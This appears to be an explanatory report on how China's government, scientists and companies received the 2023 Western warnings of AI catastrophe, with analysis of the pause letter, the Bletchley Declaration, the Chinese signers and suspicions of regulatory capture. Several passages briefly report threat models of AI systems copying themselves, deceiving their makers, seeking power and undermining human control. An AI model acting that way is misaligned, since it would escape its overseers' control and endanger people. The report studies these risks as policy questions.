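# How China Received Western Warnings of AI Catastrophe in 2023

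## What were the 2023 warnings, and why ask how China received them?

In 2023 scientists, company heads and governments warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and some said it could lead to human extinction. Most of the warnings came from North America and Europe. China was the main AI rival of the states behind them, especially the United States. Yet some Chinese scientists signed the warnings, and in November the Chinese government signed an international declaration that acknowledged the danger. Observers have disagreed ever since about what those signatures meant. The Chinese leadership may have shared the fear, signed tactically to buy time or avoid exclusion, or wanted the status that comes with helping to write the world's rules for AI.

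### The three texts

The first warning was the pause letter, dated 22 March 2023 and published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model of the American company OpenAI. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Fortune pointed out that they did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

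On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence extinction statement. Its signers held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not ask for any particular measure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signers including the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors at Chinese universities.

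Governments wrote the third text, the Bletchley Declaration. Britain published it on 1 November, the opening day of its two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the agreement of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters, 2023). The signatories accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might do catastrophic harm, and they resolved to study the risks together (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The Declaration is not binding. Governments had the power to order a halt, unlike the people who had demanded one in March, but they settled for research and dialogue.

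### What it takes to accept a warning

Scholars of international relations call what the signers were attempting "securitization", the process by which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that it needs exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the idea its standard form in a 1998 book, starting from the point in the philosophy of language that people sometimes do a thing by saying it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, repeats their examples of placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. Calling something a security threat is also such an act. The speaker claims that something valuable (the "referent object") will not survive, and so claims a right to act outside the ordinary rules. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck 2006) quotes the 1998 book's basic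 version of the message: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant".

Acts of this kind can fail, as a bet does when nobody takes it. Buzan and his co-authors therefore called the speaker's claim only a "securitizing move", and reserved the word "securitization" for cases where the speaker has convinced an audience that breaking the rules is legitimate. In Taureck's summary, a complete case has a threat to existence, emergency action, and a change in relations between the parties because somebody has broken free of rules.

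By that standard, the pause letter was an ambitious move. Its signers named a threat, the loss of control of civilization, and proposed an emergency measure against it. The extinction statement describes a threat but proposes no emergency measure. Bletchley is harder to classify, because the governments there accepted much of the description of the danger but adopted no exceptional measures. On a strict reading of the theory, nobody securitized anything at Bletchley, including China. The phrase "China accepted the warnings" therefore needs care. A government can accept that a danger is real without accepting that it justifies giving something up, and signing a non-binding text is evidence, at most, that the government was willing to be seen agreeing with the description.

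The 1998 book barely explains why some audiences accept a securitizing claim and others refuse it. Wertman and Kaunert (2022) consider the audience the main part of the theory that still needs development, though no securitization can succeed without one. Thierry Balzacq argued in a 2005 article that acceptance depends on the audience's situation as well as the speaker's words: what the audience already believes and fears, whether it thinks the speaker knowledgeable and trustworthy, and whether it has the power to grant or refuse what the speaker wants. For example, people need little persuading of a flood when water is already at the door, but they may distrust a flood warning from a neighbour who has been trying to buy their house.

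A rival state is an unusual audience on all these counts. In the textbook case, a government addresses its own parliament or public, which will share its fate. No one could outvote China or order it to comply, and a global measure needed its participation. Sheehan (2023) notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that China is the world's largest producer of AI research. Its consent therefore mattered a great deal, but the people asking for it came largely from the countries, and in some cases the companies, that China was trying to catch. An honest scientist would say "This is too dangerous to continue" about a technology that might kill everyone, but a competitor who wanted China to slow down could say the same thing.

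Western governments complicated matters by treating AI as two kinds of threat at once. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of twenty-five public statements by government agencies, technical bodies and media, describes a tension between treating AI as a matter of national security and treating it as a risk to humanity as a whole, and traces both approaches to institutional, ideological and geopolitical factors. China is a necessary partner in addressing a risk to all humanity, but may well be the danger when the concern is national security. In the autumn of 2023, Chinese officials were hearing both messages from the West within the same few weeks.

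Even if China sincerely accepted the warnings, its response need not look like a Western one. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that their rhetoric about AI risk has converged but their practical responses still differ, because the institutions in each place interpret the threat by their own logic. In China, the differences begin with the vocabulary.

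### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", the absence of accidents, and "security", the absence of threats to the state or public order. In a 2018 speech Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of the Communist Party, told officials to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. He could have meant that AI should be safe, as a researcher in California might who worries that a powerful system will escape its operators, or that it should be secure, protecting the state because foreigners cannot subvert it or cut it off. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, prefers the second reading in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). He argues that in the years when senior leaders repeated the phrase, the context pointed to national security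 and sovereign control.

In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI, in a policy document that comes out every five years. The clause appears in a part of the document about public emergencies, after passages on food and drug safety and on biological hazards. A separate section covers the content that chatbots generate. Sheehan concludes with some confidence that the leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, not censorship, though he could not tell which dangers.

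Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, thinks Western readers have become too generous with such passages. He cites a standard that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, also under the heading of AI *anquan*. It lists 31 risks that developers must guard against. Some match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

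The two men are reading different documents, and each is probably right about his own. A reader can't tell what *anquan* means in a Chinese text from the word alone, and has to look at the surrounding words and which office wrote the text.

### Who can speak for China

Sheehan found little sign that Xi personally decided AI policy up to the middle of 2023, though outsiders often suppose that he decides everything. State media had not credited Xi with directing the AI regulations, and many of their provisions came from academics and think tanks. Xi and the Party centre set the direction, and no ministry will contradict a wish that Xi has expressed. A text in Xi's name, or a decision of the Central Committee, deserves more weight than any other document, even though such texts are short and leave the detail to others.

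In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a set of ethical norms that included a demand that AI always remain under human control. Sheehan treats the document as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. Two years later, almost the same demand appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's principles that Xi himself announced, which gave the demand higher official standing.

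That ministry is responsible for research and ethics. Its vice minister Wu Zhaohui, a former AI researcher, represented China at Bletchley. The ministry understands the technical argument, but it did not co-sign the binding rules on recommendation algorithms or synthetic media. Its statements are therefore best read as informed opinion inside the government, not as a commitment by the whole government.

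The binding rules come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and, in draft, on chatbots and other generative AI in April 2023. The CAC's documents are the best guide to what Chinese companies must do, but they are weak evidence of whether anybody in Beijing worries about extinction. The CAC exists to control online content, and the evaluations in its early AI rules were meant to stop politically sensitive material and protect certain user rights.

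The foreign ministry is an authoritative source for the position China states to other governments. It is a much less useful source on domestic policy, because it issued none of the notable documents that Sheehan lists in Chinese AI governance up to 2023.

Scientists' views are the hardest to weigh. Sheehan argues that Chinese scientists influence policy more than American scientists do, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American ones to lead public debate. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. In 2021 he co-authored a paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself would by default bring catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. He can bring an idea to the leadership, but he cannot commit the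 leadership to it. Sheehan found the debate over AI rules unusually open by Chinese standards, yet few participants would go against the Party's ideology. When a senior Chinese scientist warns in public about AI, the safest inference is that the authorities tolerate the view, though some of them may also hold it.

Companies can speak for their own products, and they occasionally shape policy. For example, Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, popularised the bland term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the regulation. But a company cannot legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the CAC, so its statements are doubtful evidence of what officials privately think.

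State media are most useful as commentary on Party decisions, and the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, matters most. Even official commentaries can interpret the same decision differently. After the July 2024 decision, an official explainer mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a *People's Daily* opinion piece called for work on "frontier safety technology" for large models. An outsider can learn from such a piece that a reading is permissible, but not that it has prevailed.

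### Where China stood in 2023

In 2017, long before the warnings, the Chinese government adopted a plan for major breakthroughs in AI by 2025 and world leadership by 2030. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 showed how far China still had to go. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), an article in TIME, includes an interview with Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology. According to Ding, Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, was still weaker than ChatGPT a year later, and ChatGPT sometimes beat it even on questions in Chinese. Ding thought this might soon change because Chinese companies were investing heavily, but they were still working towards the level at which the pause letter's signers wanted everyone to stop.

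Being behind also affected how Chinese officials saw risk. Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and Sheehan judges that the leaders feared falling further behind the United States at least as much as they feared unsafe AI. On that view, slowing down is itself a danger, and anyone who asks for it has to show that unsafe AI is a worse one. The CAC faced a milder version of the same choice. Its April 2023 draft rules required chatbot output to be "true and accurate", which no developer knew how to guarantee, and after a lively public debate the government replaced the draft with a much less restrictive version.

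Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. On 17 October 2023 the Department of Commerce tightened the rules and extended them to resale. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and of a market economy. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told Henshall that the US policy came to "something close to economic war on China".

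Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative the day after the United States issued the new controls. Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui sat in the opening session at Bletchley with Gina Raimondo, the American secretary of commerce, whose department had written the controls.

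## Which Chinese scientists signed the warnings, and for whom did they speak?

Wu Zhaohui went to Bletchley to speak for his government. In the seven months before the summit, at least a dozen people working in mainland China or Hong Kong signed warnings about AI, each nominally as an individual. But China's leading universities and research institutes belong to the state, so most of the signers were state employees, and some advised the government. What their signatures reveal about Beijing depends on exactly what they agreed to and whether they needed permission to sign.

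### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The signers of the pause letter interviewed for the South China Morning Post's April 2023 report, *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, had little else in common. Cai Hengjin, a professor of AI at Wuhan University, was the most alarmed. He said some people had thought that humanity had decades or even centuries before AI outgrew it, but "we only have a couple of years". He did not expect a smarter machine to be kind by nature, and proposed that people use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI in the metaverse and "coach it to be good".

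The other signatories had more ordinary worries than the loss of control of civilization, so their signatures are weak evidence of Chinese support for that warning. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, expected GPT-4 and its successors to put many people out of work. He hoped for better coordination among the big companies, and told the South China Morning Post that he did not agree with everything in the letter. Zhao Yaxiong, who had worked at Amazon and now ran a software start-up, disliked the new practice of using ChatGPT to grade research papers. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mainly about coursework. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it settled on a policy.

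Two other signers had more standing. One was Huang Tiejun, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the public statements of three senior researchers. Huang is a professor at Peking University and a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that built some of China's first large language models. A pause would have done little to slow his laboratory, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and Chinese developers had not yet caught up with GPT-4. In a 2025 interview, Huang preferred to speed up defences, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp.

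The other was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His research centre also surveyed 566 people in China about the letter for *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, records his signature in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI collected only statements that point towards cooperation, so the memo is a good source for what particular people said but not for how common their views are.

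Zeng also signed the extinction statement. When it came out, TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named three Chinese people among its more than 370 signatories. Besides Zeng, they were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's leading university for science and engineering. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Zhan was an assistant professor there.

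The public list under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains more Chinese names than that. Cai Hengjin is on it, as is Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. It also includes Hongwei Qin, a research director at the AI company SenseTime; Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at TikTok's owner, ByteDance; and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. A few academics at Hong Kong universities also appear. The list gives no dates, so some of these people may have signed long after May 2023.

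### Two texts in October 2023

The Chinese signatories in October were much more senior than the earlier ones. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He spent thirty years at American universities, returned to China in 2004, and created an undergraduate class whose graduates have founded some of the country's leading AI companies. Sheehan thinks he is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, studies technology policy and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

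Both men co-authored a paper that first appeared that month as "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". *Science* published it the following May under a new title, and this report discusses that version. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned that companies were building systems able to pursue goals on their own, and that nobody yet knew how to make sure the goals were the intended ones. Such a system might copy itself across servers, win people's trust, or exploit flaws in the software that runs banks and armies. Companies and governments might instead hand over control themselves, because those that kept paying people to check the machines would lose to competitors that did not. The paper warned that the unchecked advance of AI could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Four of the 25 authors worked in China: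 Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law.

The second text came out of a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The organisers released the joint statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces it in English and Chinese. Four of the 19 signers held posts in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, and Hongjiang Zhang, the chairman of BAAI.

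The two texts are easy to confuse. A press report shared on an online forum as *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body* described a statement by Chinese academics on their way to Bletchley. The report listed mandatory registration and auditing of advanced systems, instant shutdown procedures, 30 per cent of research budgets for safety, and an international regulator. Most of that list is in the Ditchley statement, whose signers wanted governments to make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted clear red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, "including all copies". But they asked for an international "coordination process" and a network of safety institutions, not a regulator.

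The paper does not include shutdown procedures. Bengio and colleagues did ask regulators to require the registration of "key information" on frontier systems, and governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Both texts include the demand that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

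The English and Chinese versions of the Ditchley statement also differ. In English, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese version uses *jiang* ("will") instead of "may". The translator may have been careless, but an official who read the Chinese version would have seen a stronger claim.

The Chinese signers' call for registration was a modest request of their own country, where companies already had to file their chatbots with the internet regulator. The spending demand was much bigger, since companies trying to catch up with OpenAI would have had to spend a third of their research money on safety. The statement also asks governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion, which could have benefited several signers who direct institutes eligible for the money.

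All four Chinese signers at Ditchley also signed the next statement, which came out of the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024. It listed red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying or improving themselves on their own, seeking power and deceiving their makers. The signers now included Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. In Venice that September, the group called AI safety a global public good and proposed international agreements for handling emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, it warned that some AI systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth statement, which Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed. It focuses on the risk that, within a year, criminals or terrorists with little skill might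 be able to mount some cyberattacks that only states can mount today.

Outside the dialogues, the same two men signed a tougher open letter. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reports that the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, the publisher of the pause letter, and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support.

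### Older Chinese worries

Some Chinese researchers were writing about these dangers in Chinese long before any Western organisation asked them to sign a warning. In January 2015 Huang Tiejun published a newspaper article on whether people could build a "super brain". He saw no fundamental obstacle and thought the answer would be clear within ten years. He was more hopeful than afraid because he imagined humanity merging into something greater, but he admitted that humanity might meet devils instead of angels.

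Six years later Huang and Gao Wen were listed last among the seven authors on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The paper traces the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities, to three sources: people cannot see why such a system does what it does, its algorithms and hardware may fail, and it may develop a will of its own that nobody can control. Sheehan quotes the paper's warning that catastrophe is the default result. The paper's reason is that each time the machine improves itself, it gets better at making the next improvement, until it far surpasses human intelligence.

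The argument was not new. *Technical Countermeasures* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. It also cites Huang's 2015 article and a 2018 exchange about AGI between Huang and another Chinese scientist, Zhou Zhihua. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises the paper for using "consciousness" to mean a useful ability to learn in one place and whatever lets a machine escape control in another. *Technical Countermeasures* also recommends artificial evolution as a way to give machines human values, but a paragraph later calls it extremely difficult.

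The paper's funding may matter more than its quality in judging what Beijing knew. The money came from an advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, one of the state's main sources of technical advice. The project's title pairs *anquan* with *zizhu kekong*, a stock phrase for technology that China controls by itself. A project about national self-reliance had paid for an argument that a machine might escape human control. The idea was circulating inside the advisory system two years before the pause letter, though the funding does not prove that any leader read the paper.

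Some Chinese scientists worried about AI for reasons other than superintelligence. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, told a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still primitive, because nobody could reliably control a neural network. People had expected this to happen only when robots became as clever as humans, he said. He was thinking more of fraud with faked video than of extinction. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

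Zeng Yi briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI on 18 July 2023, and the passages that MIRI quotes go further than the extinction statement he had signed in May. He told the Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. About the long term, he said that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. China's ambassador was there to state the government's position, so Zeng did not have to. But the next day the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper known for its nationalism, published Zeng's text.

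### Did they have permission?

Public statements by Chinese experts are hard to interpret, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three possibilities. A prominent scientist may be repeating a message that officials gave him. He may be performing for an international audience because he wants to belong to a global circle of far-sighted people. Or he may be saying what he thinks within the limits the Party allows, which are fairly wide as long as the leadership has not settled on a view.

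Good circumstantial evidence suggests that officials at least approved of the signatures. Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that wrote the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethical norms in 2021. Zeng Yi sits on China's national committee for AI governance, according to SCAI's conference biography *Yi Zeng* (2025). Hongjiang Zhang chaired a state-supported laboratory. People in such positions have a lot to lose and would be unlikely to sign something they expected to anger the government. No one seems to have punished them. In 2024 Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. The scientists at the Beijing dialogue presented their red lines to senior officials, who were enthusiastic by the organisers' account. This year Tsinghua advertised the London signatures on its website.

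Most of this evidence, however, dates from after October 2023, when Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative declared that AI must always remain under human control. After that, scientists could say the same without danger. Those who signed the pause letter and the extinction statement did so earlier, when they had no such protection but also no clear Party line to contradict. Tolerance is enough to explain their signatures. The extinction list also includes Audrey Tang, then the digital minister of Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. This is weak evidence that nobody vetted the list with much care, because the mainland scientists may have signed before Tang did.

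State media give little help in settling this question. *China Daily*'s "Superintelligence development" (2026) warns that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and such an article would not appear if the subject were forbidden. But *China Daily* is an English-language newspaper that the state publishes largely for foreigners, so the article may be part of an effort to look responsible.

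The same suspicion does not fit the scientists very well. Many of the speeches and articles that the essay on Chinese scientists draws on are in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, so they were probably not meant to fool foreigners. Several scientists had also held their views for years; Yao was raising AI safety in talks from about 2020. They also disagree with one another, which people reading from a script would not do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility. Yao told the same conference that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

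Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, reached a similar view of the people involved after dozens of interviews. They describe Yao, Xue and Fu Ying as "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their connections to push an idea into government, and think the group's fear of catastrophe is probably genuine. They are more doubtful about the government's motives. Members of the group later set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and colleagues think official support for it probably came mainly from a wish to take part in international discussions. If they are right, the government could have been content with Yao's signature for tactical reasons even if he signed sincerely, so evidence of his convictions can't establish what Xi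 believes.

The convictions still matter because academics influence Chinese policy. University presidents, as Singer and colleagues point out, are generally Party officials, which helps ideas reach the leadership and also keeps research in line with national goals. The demand that AI stay under human control appeared first in the norms of Xue's committee, a group of government advisers, and later in Xi's initiative. It may have reached Xi's drafters through the committee, though the phrase is common enough that they could have found it elsewhere.

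### Who did not sign

The hundreds of names at the top of the extinction statement's public list include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no head of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or ByteDance. None of the heads of these five Chinese companies signed the Ditchley statement either. Gao Wen, who led the Politburo's first study session on AI, is also missing from the Ditchley statement and the October paper.

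The executives may have had reasons for not signing other than disbelief in the danger. They tend to keep out of policy debates, and they were waiting for the internet regulator to approve their first chatbots, which made it an odd moment to announce that their industry might end the human race. Some Chinese AI companies and executives have signed safety texts since. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments from an industry alliance that works under a ministry's guidance. The China Media Project considers that pledge a perfect example of Western observers imagining that Chinese ideas have converged with their own. Even so, the pledge suggests that Chinese companies will sign a safety text when the invitation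 comes from within China.

The executives' absence meant that nobody behind the Chinese warnings in 2023 could have ordered Baidu or Alibaba to stop training larger models. Those warnings came from professors, researchers and the founders of small firms. In the United States, some of the people who warned about extinction could have given that order at their own companies. One well-known Chinese founder, the head of the internet security company Qihoo 360, dismissed the idea of a pause.

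## Why did some in China see calls to pause AI as a competitive move?

The Chinese executives who did not sign the warnings had reason to distrust them. Most of the people calling for a slowdown came from the United States, which led in AI and whose government was already restricting China's supply of advanced chips. A suspicious observer could see the warnings of catastrophe as a way to protect American companies or prolong the American lead.

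The fullest Chinese statements of this argument date from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown and in the same essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. The evidence from 2023 is weaker. *Survey* (Corvino and Li 2024), a study of student opinion in Beijing, mentions a December 2023 press report in which some observers suspected that Western "AI doomerism" was an attempt to hold back the Global South, but it does not identify the observers as Chinese. Chinese readers could easily have made the argument in the spring of 2023, since the facts behind it were public. It may not have been a good argument then, because the signers of the pause letter and Amodei asked for different things.

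### The grounds for suspicion

The best-known signer of the pause letter was Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later left it. In *Halting AI*, a commentary for the Indian news site Firstpost, Das (2023) advised readers to be skeptical of Musk's warning. His car company, Tesla, was developing AI, and he was reportedly hiring a team to build a rival to ChatGPT. Musk did launch an AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six-month pause he had asked for would have ended.

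The extinction statement was an easier target, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Signing committed them to nothing, and they went on training larger models. Chinese critics later used this kind of contrast to judge whether AI companies were sincere. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that a company that truly wanted to slow down would act accordingly. It pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market and had promised Amazon more than $100 billion for computing power over ten years, and that OpenAI had just released a new model.

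Whether the companies kept building AI is a weak test of whether they meant their warnings. A company may fear a race and still keep running, because if it stops alone, a less worried rival will take the lead. That is why the signers of the pause letter wanted everyone to stop together. Cynical and frightened companies would both have kept building, so we cannot tell from this which they were. It does show that they gave up very little by signing the extinction statement.

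US export controls strengthened the suspicion. Since October 2022, they had imposed on Chinese laboratories roughly the restraint that the pause letter's signers wanted all laboratories to agree to. The scientists who signed the letter did not write the controls, so the controls are not evidence of the signers' motives. But an official in Beijing had good reason to expect the restraint on China to stay in place whether or not American companies chose to pause.

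The last step in the critics' argument, and the strongest, concerned who would write the rules. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University explained that safety tests, outside audits and compliance departments cost money, which established companies can afford and newcomers often can't, so a rule that applies equally to everyone may still slow the followers more than the leaders. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry obtains rules that protect its own interests.

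Both researchers were talking about 2026, but their point also applies to 2023. The pause letter's signers wanted new regulators for AI, and in their October paper, Bengio and colleagues asked governments to be ready to license the most capable systems. If American and British experts designed the licensing tests, Chinese companies would have to meet standards set by their competitors.

Western critics made the same complaint for reasons unrelated to China. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He had an interest too, because Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from strict licensing.

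Some people also suspected China of wanting the pause for its own advantage. Das thought China was in much the same position as Musk. Without the latest chips, Chinese companies would find it extremely hard to build anything better than GPT-4, and Baidu had just backed out of a public showing of Ernie Bot, so a pause would give them time. Within a few weeks of the letter, people could describe the same six-month pause as helping either the leader or the follower.

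### What six months would have done to the gap

A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows which description fits the letter better. Suppose the leader has just matched GPT-4, the follower is 18 months behind, and each normally makes one month of progress per month. Measured in months of progress relative to GPT-4, the leader starts at 0 and the follower at −18. The table gives their positions six months later.

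| Illustrative case | Leader | Follower | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | +6 | −12 | 18 |
| Only the leader stops | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| Nobody may go beyond GPT-4 level | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| Nobody may go beyond GPT-4 level, and chip restrictions halve the follower's speed | 0 | −15 | 15 |
| No pause, and chip restrictions halve the follower's speed | +6 | −15 | 21 |
| Everyone stops where they are | 0 | −18 | 18 |

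If only signatories pause, the effect depends on whether the leader signs. A follower's signature changes nothing, because the follower has no work above GPT-4's level to stop. If the leader signs, it loses six months and its lead shrinks from 18 months to 12. A pause that binds everyone has the same effect, because the follower would still be a year below the limit when the pause ended. The two cases would differ only if the pause lasted more than 18 months, because an unbound follower would then overtake the leader instead of having to stop at the same level.

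A pause still helps the follower even when chip restrictions slow it down. If the original gap is G, the pause lasts for time T, and the follower moves at a fraction r of the leader's normal speed, then the gap is G − rT after a pause and G + (1 − r)T without one. The pause therefore leaves the gap smaller by T than it would otherwise be, however slow the follower is, provided that the follower has not yet reached the limit. With the chip restrictions in the table, for instance, the gap is 15 months with a pause and 21 without.

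The example favors the follower by assuming that the leader makes no progress during the pause. A laboratory barred from training a larger model can still improve its methods and buy chips, and it may later make up some of the lost time. If it recovered four of the six months, the gap in the simple case would end at 16 months instead of 12. The follower might also slow down, since followers learn from what leaders publish. A leader that kept training in secret would lose no time, and the signers did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, which was a serious weakness from Beijing's point of view. But unless the leader cheated or progressed faster by stopping, the pause would still narrow the gap.

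The three heads of leading laboratories who signed the extinction statement did not sign the pause letter. This counts against the idea that the letter was a plot to preserve the American lead, since their companies held that lead. Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

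Other measures would have been much worse for the follower. Suppose governments require a licence for any system above the level of GPT-4, and the leader gets one immediately. The follower reaches that level after 18 months and then waits a year for its own licence. The leader keeps working throughout, so the gap grows from 18 months to 30. If regulators decide the follower can't be trusted, it may never get a licence.

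A lasting freeze would also hurt a country that was behind if it kept every country at its current level, because the gap would never close. A permanent limit at GPT-4's level would do less harm, since that country could catch up. But it would still keep that country from taking the lead, and taking the lead was the aim of the Chinese government's 2017 plan.

A Chinese critic in 2023 therefore had a weak case against the six-month pause itself, but a much better one against what might come after it. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop, and wanted regulators in place before the race resumed. Someone who distrusted the signers could accept all the arithmetic above and still fear that a temporary halt that favoured China would lead to permanent rules that might not favour it.

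### What people in China told the pollsters

Zeng Yi's group, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, ran an anonymous online survey in China about the letter. By 4 April 2023, less than a week after the letter's release, 566 people from most of the country's provinces had responded. A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 had the support of 27.39 per cent, and another 5.65 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models. Another 30.57 per cent opposed a pause, and 29.51 per cent thought it would have no effect. The researchers did not explain the remaining 7 per cent or so.

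Opinion on the pause proposed in the letter split roughly into thirds. Opposition was highest among people who worked on large models, at 45.71 per cent, but more than 24 per cent of AI researchers supported the pause.

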